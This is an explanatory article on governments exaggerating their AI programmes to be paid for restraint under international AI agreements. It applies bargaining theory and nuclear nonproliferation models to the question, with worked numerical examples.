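# Exaggerating AI programmes to be paid for restraint

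## What does it mean to exaggerate an AI programme for payment?

An international agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence might offer states something in return for stopping or never starting their AI programmes. A state likely to receive such an offer has a reason to make its programme look bigger, closer to success or harder to give up than it is, because a more alarming programme should attract a better offer. Governments have bargained over nuclear weapons in this way for decades but have barely begun to do so over AI, so most of the evidence on how such bargains go wrong comes from the nuclear record.

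Suppose the government of a mid-sized country with cheap electricity announces a national AI programme: a data centre with 100,000 specialised chips, a new laboratory, and a model that rivals the world's best within three years. So far it owns a few hundred chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) prices sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000. At that price, the data centre's chips would cost roughly $3 billion, and nobody abroad knows whether the government ever meant to spend it. A year later, a coalition of states that fears an uncontrolled race offers the government money, cheap use of existing AI systems and help with its power grid if it drops the programme. The government accepts. The coalition may have stopped a real effort to build a dangerous technology, or it may have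 paid the government to drop a plan it never intended to carry out.

The coalition here is the state or group of states that offers benefits in return for restraint. Restraint is a commitment to stop, limit or never begin developing frontier AI.

### Frontier AI and the nonproliferation bargain

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the standard keeps rising. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier AI states as the countries that host the companies developing those systems. In January 2025 that meant mainly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Both countries clearly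 have serious programmes, so the doubt is about the states behind them, which may have money, electricity and ambition, but whose plans may or may not succeed.

Above all, such a state needs compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI systems. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model. Chips are also physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so they are easier to find and count than ideas or software. For these reasons, most of the treaty proposals compared in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) set the threshold for regulation in FLOP, at levels from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for a halt to the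 development of superhuman AI, would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times that much.

The usual model for rewarding states that hold back is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear sites. In exchange, the treaty promises them the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Such an exchange of benefits for restraint is called a nonproliferation bargain. Scher and colleagues model the preamble of their own draft on the NPT's and note that the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, although India,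 Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons outside it and North Korea left it. The treaty is under some strain. Its 2026 review conference ended without agreement on a final document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

The NPT formally gives all its non-nuclear members the same terms, whatever they might have built. A deal with a single country can instead be based on that country's programme. In the 1990s, for example, the United States and its partners offered North Korea fuel and reactors in talks about what it would take to freeze its nuclear programme. Exaggeration is most profitable in negotiations of this kind, where the offer depends on what the country seems to have.

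### What payers might offer

Dennis and colleagues sort the benefits that frontier AI states could offer into three forms. These states could share the inputs to AI development, such as compute, data and skilled people. They could give access to finished systems through applications, programming interfaces or open-source release. Or they could hand over money from company profits or tax revenue. Many of the arguments for sharing concern growth in poorer countries, or those countries' wish not to depend on foreign technology, and have nothing to do with restraint.

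But Dennis and colleagues also describe a trade in which the leading states credibly promise a share of the gains to a state further back if it cuts its own AI investment. That state may do better by accepting than by entering a risky, winner-takes-all race. They liken this conditional deal to Atoms for Peace, the American initiative of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain military uses.

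Some forms of payment could undo the restraint they buy. Dennis and colleagues point to models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, which tempts the laggard to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Chips are the clearest example, because a state that had only talked about a frontier programme could start one with enough of the payer's chips. A state paid in money could buy chips, but more slowly and, under export controls, less certainly. Access to a model that runs on the payer's own computers gives away the least, but the payer can switch it off, which would leave a state that had wound down its own programme in reliance on that access worse off than before.

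One answer is to tie access to chips to inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches an agreement whose members would withhold large quantities of the most advanced chips from any state that did not comply with an international agency's safeguards. Scher and colleagues go further in their draft agreement, which allows only parties to own or operate chips that could, without supervision, lead to superintelligence. Part of the reward for joining is therefore that a country can keep using its own chips. They also propose security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements, and economic sanctions for states that do not join. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, also ties benefits to safety conditions by combining redistribution of economic gains and technology transfer with the non-proliferation of dangerous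 capabilities.

Threats are another way to obtain restraint. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to bring China into a mutual slowdown, since China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A government that expects to be punished for having a frontier programme has reason to play it down, whereas one that expects to be rewarded for giving it up has reason to exaggerate it. Most payers would keep both threats and payments available, which gives other states reasons to do either.

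As of early December 2026, no state is known to have been paid to forgo frontier AI. The two leading states, the United States and China, have reached more modest agreements. In September they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, according to the American treasury secretary, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Their dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Governments have pledged money for AI abroad, but the $100 million that Dennis and colleagues cite, from the United States for capacity and access in developing countries, was meant to spread the use of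 AI rather than to buy restraint.

### Capability, intention and loss

A government that wants to be paid for restraint can exaggerate what it is able to build, what it intends to build, or what it would lose by stopping.

Capability covers the chips a state owns, the engineers it employs, the quality of its models and the time it would need to reach the frontier. The government in the invented case overstates its capability if it lets foreign visitors believe that its few hundred chips are only the first delivery and that many more are on order. This is the easiest of the three claims to test, because one can check whether chips, buildings and power lines exist.

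Intention concerns what the state would do if nobody paid. A rich country may have a large data centre and good researchers but plan only to run chatbots for its own citizens. If it threatens to train a frontier model unless someone makes it an offer, an inspector who counted its chips would find every number correct. The government would still be misrepresenting its intention, because it has not decided to train the model and does not expect to.

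Loss is the growth, military advantage, prestige and jobs a state would give up by stopping. Even a government with a real programme that it fully intends to finish can exaggerate this loss. The United States and China might have the most room to do so. Their programmes are clearly visible, but nobody can say with confidence how much they would lose by halting them. Dennis and colleagues cite some economists who expect AI to have a modest effect on growth and others who take very large effects seriously.

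These claims depend on one another. A state that could not build a frontier system, or would not have tried, gives up little by promising not to, so a payer will believe a claim of heavy loss only if it already believes the state could and would have built one. A state can also make a false claim about capability true by spending money. If the invented government really buys its 100,000 chips, but only to be paid for removing them, it is overbuilding, and the only thing it misrepresents is why it bought them.

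### Other reasons to exaggerate

States exaggerate their technology for many reasons, which can be distinguished by what the state wants its audience to do. A government that exaggerates its AI programme for payment wants the payer to believe that the programme is worth stopping and can still be stopped, and it has to show some willingness to give the programme up. This differs from bluffing to deter an attack, where the government wants to keep its programme and convince rivals that it can already hurt them.

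The two aims can conflict, because an unfinished programme may frighten other states without protecting its owner. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let members sabotage, seize or, as a last resort, destroy AI hardware where credible evidence points to a forbidden attempt at superintelligence. A state that exaggerated its programme too convincingly could provide some of that evidence itself.

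An announcement for investors promises returns, and investors do not want to hear that the government would cancel the project for a fee. Voters may care more about pride and jobs, and a ribbon-cutting can satisfy them whether or not any foreign government notices. But one speech can serve all these audiences, and a claim a minister made to please voters may still raise the price when a payer appears two years later. By then the original motive matters little to the payer, which is bargaining over a smaller programme than the one it has heard about.

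### A numerical example

Suppose two states both declare that they will build frontier AI unless someone pays them to stop. One is a serious state, which would pursue frontier AI without payment. The other is a pretender, which would pursue little or nothing but claims otherwise to get paid. Whether a state is serious or a pretender is its type. This type is private information, because the state knows it and the payer does not. The political scientist James Fearon gave a well-known explanation of failed bargains based on private information and the incentive to misrepresent it.

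All gains and losses in this example are measured on one scale, in arbitrary units. The serious state loses 10 by stopping, the value it expected from its programme. The pretender loses 2, because even a thin programme has some staff and prestige attached, and a promise never to start a serious programme prevents it from changing its mind later. These figures are the states' reservation prices, the smallest payments for which each would truly accept restraint. The payer gains 30 if the serious state stops and 1 if the pretender does.

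| | Serious state | Pretender |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping to the state (its reservation price) | 10 | 2 |
| Value of stopping it to the payer | 30 | 1 |
| Joint gain from a deal | 20 | −1 |

Sorting states into two types is a simplification. Real states fall in between, and a divided government may not know which type it is until it has to pay for the chips.

If the payer could see each state's type, it would offer the serious state something between 10 and 30, which would leave both better off. It would offer the pretender nothing, since the pretender would need at least 2 for something worth only 1 to the payer. But the payer hears the same declaration from both. If it believes the pretender and pays 10, the pretender gains 8 by overstating its capability and intention, and the payer loses 9. The serious state can also gain by exaggerating. It would settle for 10, but the payer would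 still gain from a deal at 25, so a serious state that convincingly overstates its loss could get 15 more than it needed.

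## Why is a state's own account of its programme not believed?

A payer risks bad bargains because it cannot trust what a state says its programme is worth. The standard explanation for this distrust comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments that weigh costs and benefits ever fight, when they could settle on the same terms without the cost of fighting.

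### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B both want a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs them c_A and c_B. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If they divide the territory peacefully and A gets a share x, both do better than they would by fighting whenever

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever war is costly.

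In Fearon's numerical example, two states are dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. The argument assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the states can divide what they are disputing. If they cannot divide it, one state can often compensate the other with money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

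The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Fearon does not think this disagreement explains much by itself. Two rational governments with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, it must be because each knows something the other does not, such as how good its army is or how many losses it would accept. They could share this information, find the range and avoid the war.

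Each government wants a large share of any settlement, and a state that seems stronger or more determined gets better terms. It therefore has a reason to overstate its capability and resolve, and its opponent has a reason to discount what it says. Sometimes a state gains by looking weak instead. This combination of private information and an incentive to misrepresent it is the first of Fearon's two main explanations for war.

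The crisis of July 1914 is one of his illustrations. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but Russia would have said much the same if it had been bluffing, and the warning had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

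Leaders often revise their view of how determined an opponent is, but Fearon admits that he knew of no clear historical case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning because the other side stood firm. Of the claims a state might make about its AI programme, those about what it intends and what it would lose are the closest to claims about determination.

### The best single offer

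A payment for restraint can also have a bargaining range, which runs from the state's reservation price to the value of its restraint to the payer. In the running example, the serious state has a range of 10 to 30 and the pretender has none. Unlike two states on the brink of war, which know that some settlement would suit them both, a payer does not know whether there is a deal worth making.

A second numerical example isolates the effect of hidden prices. Suppose the payer faces many states whose reservation prices are spread evenly from 0 to 20, and that stopping any one of them is worth 15 to the payer. The payer knows this spread but not any particular state's price. It makes each state a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, x.

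A state accepts if its price is below x, which happens with probability x/20. The payer then gains 15 − x. Its average gain per state approached is therefore

(15 − x)(x/20)

The slope of this expression is (15 − 2x)/20, which is zero at x = 7.5.

| Offer | Share of states that accept | Payer's gain from each deal | Payer's average gain per state approached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 10 | 2.50 |
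| 7.5 | 37.5% | 7.5 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 2.50 |
| 15 | 75% | 0 | 0 |

The payer's best offer is 7.5, which 37.5% of states accept. But a deal would benefit both sides for the 75% of states whose price is below 15, so half of the worthwhile deals never happen. The payer could win back the lost deals by offering more, but it would then have to pay more to the states that would have settled for 7.5 or less. A state in Fearon's model of war faces the same trade-off when it demands more territory, because it gains more if its opponent gives way but runs a greater risk that the opponent fights.

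If the payer knew every state's price, the deals would create an average gain of about 5.6 per state. With the single offer, the payer keeps half of that, the states that accept get a quarter, and the last quarter is lost.

### Why every state wants to look expensive

Suppose each state now announces its price before the payer makes an offer, and the payer promises 12 to any state that announces a price above 7.5 and 6 to the rest. A state whose true price is 3 would gain 3 by telling the truth and 9 by lying. Every state would announce a high price, so the payer would end up offering 12 to everyone, for an average gain of 1.8. The payer does better to ignore the announcements and offer 7.5 again. A state that truly needs 12 can say so, but it will be offered 7.5 like every other state and will turn it down.

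The announcement is cheap talk, a claim that costs the same to make whether it is true or false. Fearon proves a version of this result for war. He lets the threatened state make any statement it likes before the other side chooses its demand. If the demand depended on the statement, every type of state would make whichever statement brought the smallest demand, and the statement would stop being informative. In equilibrium the demand and the risk of war are the same as if nobody had spoken. (The proof covers cases in which the demanding state does not choose at random between demands. Fearon suspected that it holds more generally but could not show it.)

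A state does not want to look too expensive. If the payer believed that a state's price was 18, it would offer nothing, since restraint is worth only 15 to the payer. The state profits most when the payer believes its price is just under the most the payer would pay. A state can also try to raise that maximum by making its programme sound more dangerous.

Fearon describes two ways a state can make its claims credible. One is reputation, since a state that expects many similar negotiations may not want to be known for bluffing. That may not help much here, because a state can probably sell the same restraint only once. The other is a costly signal, an action that a bluffing state would be unwilling to take. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who backed down.

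This condition is demanding. In the running example, suppose the payer gives 20 to any state that sends a certain signal and nothing to the others. The pretender gains 18 from the payment, so the signal must cost it more than 18. The serious state gains only 10, so the signal must cost it less than 10. Whatever the payment, the signal must cost the pretender at least 8 more than it costs the serious state, because 8 is the difference between their reservation prices. Buying chips does not obviously meet this test, because both states pay the same price. It works only to the extent that the serious state would have bought the chips anyway, and less well if the pretender can resell them.

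### When talk does inform

The political scientist Robert Trager has described two situations in which a state's statements are informative even though it gives up nothing by making them. One situation applies better than the other to payment for restraint.

A state's own account can be believed in some cases where states bargain over more than one issue. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) models a state that wants two concessions, each of which may matter to it a lot or a little. The state can threaten war over them or, in another reading of the model, refuse to sign an agreement. In the paper's numerical example, a state that says only one issue matters a lot is certain to get its way on that issue. If it says both do, the other side concedes both 64% of the time and otherwise concedes nothing. A state that cares a lot about only one issue can expect a payoff of 45 from saying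 so and about 39 from claiming both, so it tells the truth and the other side can believe it.

A government negotiating over a military laboratory and a commercial chip industry might do the same. If it admits that it would close the laboratory for very little, it gives up the chance of a large payment for it, but its claim to need compensation for the industry becomes more believable. Some states would still bluff. In the same example, a state that cares about neither issue expects about 46 from claiming to care about both and 45 from claiming to care about one, so it claims both. Such talk can help a payer learn which part of a real programme a state is least willing to give up, but it does much less to expose a state with no real programme.

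In the other situation, a threat is dangerous to the state that makes it. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) begins with an example from 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and as politely as it could, that it could not promise to stay neutral. The reply took no resources to send and did not put Germany's public reputation at stake, yet Russia believed it. Trager argues that even a veiled threat might have pushed Russia into an alliance with France, and that Germany would not have run that risk unless Austria-Hungary's survival mattered to it.

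Boasting about AI can be dangerous too, since rivals might respond by cutting off a state's chips or attacking its data centres. But this danger may do little to deter pretenders. In 1876, the more Germany cared about Austria-Hungary, the more it had to gain from speaking up. When the reward is a payment for restraint, a pretender has more to gain than a serious state, because it gives up less in return. It also has less to lose from a chip embargo if it never planned to use the chips. Trager's mechanism would still help where a serious state's programme is already visible. That state runs these risks whatever it says, so boasting adds to the danger only for a pretender.

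### How general the result is

Fearon's model gives one side a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Real negotiations have counteroffers, delays and mediators, and a better procedure might reveal the truth. Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011) looks for results that hold under any procedure. It relies on the revelation principle, a theorem showing that the outcome of any bargaining game, however complicated, can also come from a simple one in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. If no such simple game guarantees peace, then no procedure does.

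In theory, whether any procedure can guarantee peace depends on what states are unsure about. If they are unsure only about each other's costs of war, some procedures can, but these must give a state the same settlement on average whatever its costs. If states with low costs got a better settlement, the others would pretend to have low costs too. If states are unsure about each other's strength and the costs of war are fairly low, no procedure can guarantee peace, although a third party could secure it with a large enough subsidy.

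If two states were both certain to stop but were paid different amounts, the one paid less would copy the other's claims. A payer that wants every worthwhile deal must therefore pay 15 to every state that accepts, which leaves it with nothing. Haggling can't improve on an offer of 7.5. To bring in states with a price of r, the payer must also pay more to every state with a lower price. When prices are evenly spread, this raises the effective cost from r to 2r, which exceeds 15 once r exceeds 7.5. The payer can do better only if it learns something about a state beyond what the state says, or if it can bargain over something other than the price and the chance of a deal.

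The serious state and the pretender are closer to Fey and Ramsay's harder case, in which one side's hidden strength affects what war is worth to the other. In the running example, the payer gains 30 or 1 depending on whether the state is serious or pretending.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts Fearon's logic but doubts that it can explain particular wars. Uncertainty and bluffing are present in many crises that end peacefully. If some visible feature showed which crises would end in war, the governments involved would notice it and adjust their demands. The remaining causes are things they could not have known, so Gartzke compares explaining a single war to explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon had already conceded that constant features of international politics cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not, and said that the mechanism had to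 be specified first.

Gartzke goes too far in treating war and peace as equally likely. His conclusion depends on assuming that a state's best demand is one that the average opponent would just accept. In his version of the $100 example, suppose the opponent's costs are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $50. The average opponent would accept a demand of at most $75, but the best demand is $65, which leads to war 30% of the time. Likewise, in the payment example, the average price is 10 but the best offer is 7.5.

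His main point still holds after this correction, and it limits what anyone can learn from a failed negotiation. The payer in the example can predict that 62.5% of states will refuse an offer of 7.5, but not which ones. Three in five of those refusals are missed deals and in the rest no deal was possible, but an outsider can't tell which are which.

### Public and private knowledge in technology races

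*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that a race between two states to build a powerful and dangerous technology is, on balance, safer when their capabilities are public, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. In the paper's model, each state can improve its chance of winning by spending less on safety, but if the winner's technology fails, the disaster harms both. When capabilities are public, states that are close together cut safety spending sharply, while states that are far apart have little reason to cut it.

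A state that is years behind the frontier therefore looks like a good candidate for openness. The case for openness is less clear for the United States and China, whose best models may be only months apart. If a small lead in AI were decisive, showing the two governments how close they are could make both more reckless.

The paper also describes a bluff that went wrong. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would believe it was far behind and give way. Instead it built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The paper's model does not cover bluffing, because it fixes in advance what each state knows. Emery-Xu and colleagues do see room for agreements that use transfers or shared technology to identify states that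 are far behind and keep them out of the race.

### The inability to commit

Fearon's second main explanation for war is that two states that keep no secrets and agree about everything may still fail to make a deal, because one of them would have a reason to break it later. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. A state paid to give up its AI programme could restart it once the money had arrived, and a payer could stop paying once the chips were gone. Even a perfect account from inspectors of what a state has today would not remove this problem, because the state could change its mind next year.

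## Does a bluff survive when the payer reasons about it?

If a state could collect a payment just by seeming to have a dangerous programme, it would have no reason to spend money on a real one. The payer can work this out too, so it should assume that the state has built nothing and offer nothing. But once payers offer nothing, a state that really wants the technology has no reason to hold back, so it builds, and the payer has something to fear again.

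*A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010) analyses this circular problem for a payer that cannot see whether a state has built a nuclear weapon. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) compares that game with one in which inspectors can see whether the state has built one. Benson and Wen use the term "extortion by ambiguity" for a state's use of doubt about its programme to win concessions.

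### The game without inspections

The game has a payer and a state that might build a weapon, and the state is either motivated or normal. A motivated state values the weapon at more than it costs to build, so it would build one if nobody interfered. A normal state has no use for one in peacetime, and the payer would not fear a normal state that had one. These types roughly match the serious state and the pretender. The state knows its type, but the payer knows only how likely each type is.

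1. The state decides whether to build. If it does, it always succeeds.
2. The payer, which has not seen that decision, either attacks or makes an offer, which may be zero. In return the state must give up any weapon and let outsiders verify that it has none.
3. If the payer has made an offer, the state accepts or refuses. If it refuses, it keeps whatever it has.

The values below are invented, but they meet the conditions that Benson and Wen set. The payer starts with 1.

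| | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the state is motivated | 0.5 |
| Payer's loss if a motivated state keeps a weapon | 0.8 |
| Value of the weapon to a motivated state | 0.3 |
| Cost of building | 0.2 |
| Payer's cost of attacking an armed state | 0.6 |
| Payer's cost of attacking an unarmed state | 0.19 |

Only two offers make sense here, 0.3 and zero. A motivated state with a weapon will give it up for 0.3 but no less. Every other state has nothing it wants to keep, so it will accept any offer, even zero. An offer of 0.2 would therefore fail to disarm the motivated states with weapons and would waste money on the rest.

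If the payer always offered 0.3, no state would build, since each could collect the 0.3 without spending 0.2. The payer would then be buying nothing and would do better to stop. But if it never paid, every motivated state would build, and the payer would lose 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 on average, so it would rather pay 0.3. Since no predictable policy is stable, each side has to use a mixed strategy, acting with a certain probability so that the other cannot tell what it will do.

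These probabilities must give neither side a reason to change course. If motivated states build with probability b, the payer loses 0.5 × b × 0.8 = 0.4b on average by offering nothing and 0.3 by offering 0.3. The two losses are equal when b is 0.75. A motivated state that builds spends 0.2 and gets 0.3, either as a payment or from the weapon, which leaves it with 0.1. If it does not build, it gets 0.3 only when the payer makes the offer, so it is indifferent when the payer does so one time in three.

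Normal states never build, because a weapon would cost them 0.2 and not improve their chance of an offer. The payer never attacks, because with 37.5% of states armed, an attack would cost it about 0.34 on average, more than the 0.3 it could pay instead.

| | Payer offers 0.3 | Payer offers nothing |
|---|---|---|
| State has a weapon | 12.5% | 25% |
| State has built nothing | 20.8% | 41.7% |

The bluff survives, though it works only a third of the time. Five in every eight payments go to a state that has built nothing. The payer knows these odds but has no better policy, because it can't tell which states have built. A state that has built nothing can collect without lying, simply by refusing to clarify. But it depends on other states really building. If motivated states built less than 75% of the time, the payer would stop making offers.

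Benson and Wen read the probabilities as the payer's uncertainty about whether the state has built a weapon, since governments do not decide on nuclear programmes at random.

The payer in this game also has to pay no matter what the verifiers find. A real payer might refuse once a state had let verifiers in and they had found an empty site. But if it paid only for weapons that states handed over, every state would have a reason to own one.

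In the 2010 paper, payments occur only alongside some risk of attack. Benson and Wen used that version to explain why the United States offered inducements to North Korea but not to India or Israel. They argued that India and Israel worried Washington less and wanted weapons at least as much, so buying them off was less urgent and more expensive. By 2012 Benson and Wen had to explain why the offers to North Korea had failed, and they suggested that North Korea might have been a motivated state that wanted weapons for status. Nobody can measure how much a government values a weapon except by watching what it does, so the model can be made to fit either outcome afterwards. It is more useful for showing what follows from a set of incentives than for establishing what a particular government's incentives were.

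### What inspections change

Now suppose that inspectors show the payer whether the state has built a weapon, but the state's motives stay hidden. If the state has built nothing, the payer no longer fears it and pays it nothing, so the bluff from the first game no longer works.

A state that has built a weapon is in a stronger position. If both normal and motivated states build one, the payer sees the weapon but knows only that its owner is equally likely to be either type. Ignoring the weapon would cost the payer 0.4 on average and attacking would cost 0.6, so the payer always buys it for 0.3. Both types can foresee this, so both spend 0.2 on building a weapon to collect 0.3. The normal state therefore overbuilds, making a weapon it has no use for only to sell it at a profit of 0.1.

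Motivated states cannot be the only ones that build. If they were, the payer would know that any state with a weapon was motivated and would certainly buy the weapon, so normal states would build too, to get the same money.

| | Without inspections | With inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated states that build | 75% | 100% |
| Normal states that build | 0% | 100% |
| Chance that the payer offers 0.3 | 1 in 3 | certain |
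| Chance that a motivated state ends up with a weapon, across all cases | 25% | 0% |
| Average spending on building | 0.075 | 0.2 |
| Payer's average result | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| State's average result | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average payment triples, from 0.1 to 0.3. The payer is no worse off, because it no longer loses 0.8 in the quarter of cases where a motivated state would have kept its weapon.

Benson and Wen take this as good news for inspections. They argue that states do not need ambiguity to get paid, so payers can use benefits to attract them into an inspections regime such as the NPT, leaving fewer dangerous weapons. That is a fair conclusion if the only harm comes from weapons that states keep. It is less comforting for a payer worried about exaggeration, because under inspection states that would have bluffed actually build, and they still extort payment.

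Inspections also lead some normal states to build when motivated states are rarer. If only one state in four is motivated and nothing else changes, then without inspections the payer loses 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 on average by ignoring the problem, so it never offers 0.3. Motivated states build and normal states do not. With inspections, if only motivated states built, the payer would buy any weapon it saw, since it would otherwise lose 0.8. Normal states therefore start building to be paid, until five in nine of them build and the payer buys two-thirds of the weapons it sees. The share of all states that build rises from a quarter to two-thirds. The share that are motivated and keep a weapon falls from 25% to about 8%, but on average neither the payer nor either type of state is better off than without inspections.

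A credible threat can end the payments. Suppose again that half of states are motivated, but that attacking an armed state costs the payer 0.25 instead of 0.6, which is less than the payment. Without inspections the result is war, because the payer expects states to arm and so attacks them, while each state expects an attack and so arms. With inspections nobody builds, attacks or pays, because the payer can limit its attacks to states that have built weapons, so a state can avoid attack by not building. This also requires that a weapon would not help a state enough in the war to justify building one. Inspections therefore end extortion in this model when the payer can respond to building in a way that costs it less than the payment would.

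Benson and Wen find that inspections make everyone better off under a wider range of conditions than ambiguity does. In a few cases, though, ambiguity can deter an attack, an effect others have called deterrence by doubt.

### Paying a state not to build

In Benson and Wen's games, the payer makes its offer after the state has had the chance to build. William Spaniel, a political scientist, asks whether a payer can stop a state from building by offering it a better deal every year. His model showed that such deals could work, although he recalls in *Bargaining over the Bomb* that he set out in 2009 to show they were doomed, thinking that strong states should have no reason to make concessions to a state that has not yet acquired any power.

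Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, finds that when building would be worthwhile for the state and the payer cannot credibly threaten war, the payer immediately makes concessions in line with the programme's value, and the state accepts them at once. In the simplest version of the model, states cannot build in secret (Duck of Minerva, *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements*, 2012).

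Suppose the two sides are dividing benefits worth 100 a year. The state gets 20 of them now and would get 40 with a nuclear weapon. Building one would cost it the equivalent of 5 a year, and for simplicity the weapon would be ready at once. Building would therefore leave the state with 40 − 5 = 35 a year. If the payer raises the state's share to 35, the state has no reason to build, and the payer keeps 65 instead of the 60 it would have if the state went ahead. The deal is possible because it saves the 5 that the weapon would cost, and here the payer keeps all of that saving.

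The deal also holds over time, but only as long as the state could still build and the payer still pays. If the state took the 35 and built anyway, it would spend 5 a year to gain 5 a year. If the payer stopped the concessions, the state would build and the payer would drop to 60.

The payer will concede nothing if the weapon is worth too little or too much to the state. If building cost the equivalent of 25 a year, the weapon would leave the state with only 15, less than the 20 it already has, and the payer could ignore the threat. If the weapon instead raised the state's share to 60 and still cost only 5, buying the state off would take 55 a year and leave the payer with 45. The payer would rather fight if a war now would leave it with 50 and the state with 20. If the payer can see any attempt to build, the state will not try and will get no concession.

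If the payer cannot see building, the same state might risk it, and the payer might attack a state that had built nothing. Spaniel argues that inspectors help by ruling out the cheapest places to build, which makes weapons more expensive. If inspections raised the cost from 5 to 12 a year, an offer of 48 would satisfy the state and leave the payer with 52, more than it would get from war. The state also gains, because it gets a dependable deal instead of a gamble. In a reply to Spaniel, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro put more weight on information. They argue that inspections work when they would catch a state in the act, because the threat of attack then deters it.

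Both effects appear in Benson and Wen's example. Information alone led every state to build. But if inspections also raised the cost of building from 0.2 to more than 0.3, no state would build even if payment were guaranteed, so the payer would have nothing to buy.

In the simplest version of Spaniel's model, a state cannot gain by bluffing, because the payer knows the costs and benefits of building. Yet the state is paid every year without having built anything. A payment to a state with no programme may be the right price for a threat the state could have carried out, so it does not prove that the payer was fooled.

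### When the payer does not know the price

In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Spaniel (2016) argues that a state may build nuclear weapons despite the deals available to it if it expects to lose the ability to build them later. It then has reason to doubt that the payer will keep paying once the threat has gone, so it builds while it can.

The other is uncertainty about what the state can do or has already done. In the earlier example, a state would get 40 with a weapon. If half of such states could build one for 5 a year and half would need to spend 15, the first group needs an offer of 35 and the second an offer of 25. If the payer offers 35 to everyone, it keeps 65. If it offers 25, it keeps 75 when a state accepts and 60 when a state builds, for an average of 67.5. The payer does better with the lower offer, even though half the states will then build weapons.

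A state can claim to have good engineers whether or not it does, so the claim is cheap talk, like any price it announces. The payer therefore does not change its offer, and the states that really are skilled build their AI programmes.

*Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* models a payer that can learn more by assisting a state's nuclear programme and seeing how well the state's own scientists do. The assistance speeds up the programme, but the payer sometimes finds the information worth it. Proliferation can still result if the payer rightly thought the state competent, but then sees misleading signs of incompetence and cuts its offer too far.

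In *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, Spaniel (2019) counts more than five times as many states that could have developed nuclear weapons as states that did, and attributes the difference to agreements. Agreements may not explain all of it, because some of those states may never have wanted weapons or may have felt safe under an ally's protection. It is hard to tell a state that went without weapons because of concessions from one that would have done so anyway. Even the Duck of Minerva post, which is sympathetic to the theory, does not call such agreements the most important reason for the small number of nuclear states.

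### How well the models fit AI

Benson and Wen assume that a state which tries to build a weapon succeeds, but a government can buy the chips, hire the engineers and still train a mediocre AI model. Suppose that a programme in their example had only an even chance of success. It would be worth 0.15 to a motivated state and cost 0.2, so the state would not start one for its own purposes. It would not start one to sell either, because once the programme existed the state would give it up for 0.15, and the payer would have no reason to offer more. Uncertain success therefore makes overbuilding less attractive, but it also lets a pretender with little to show for its spending say that its researchers have been unlucky.

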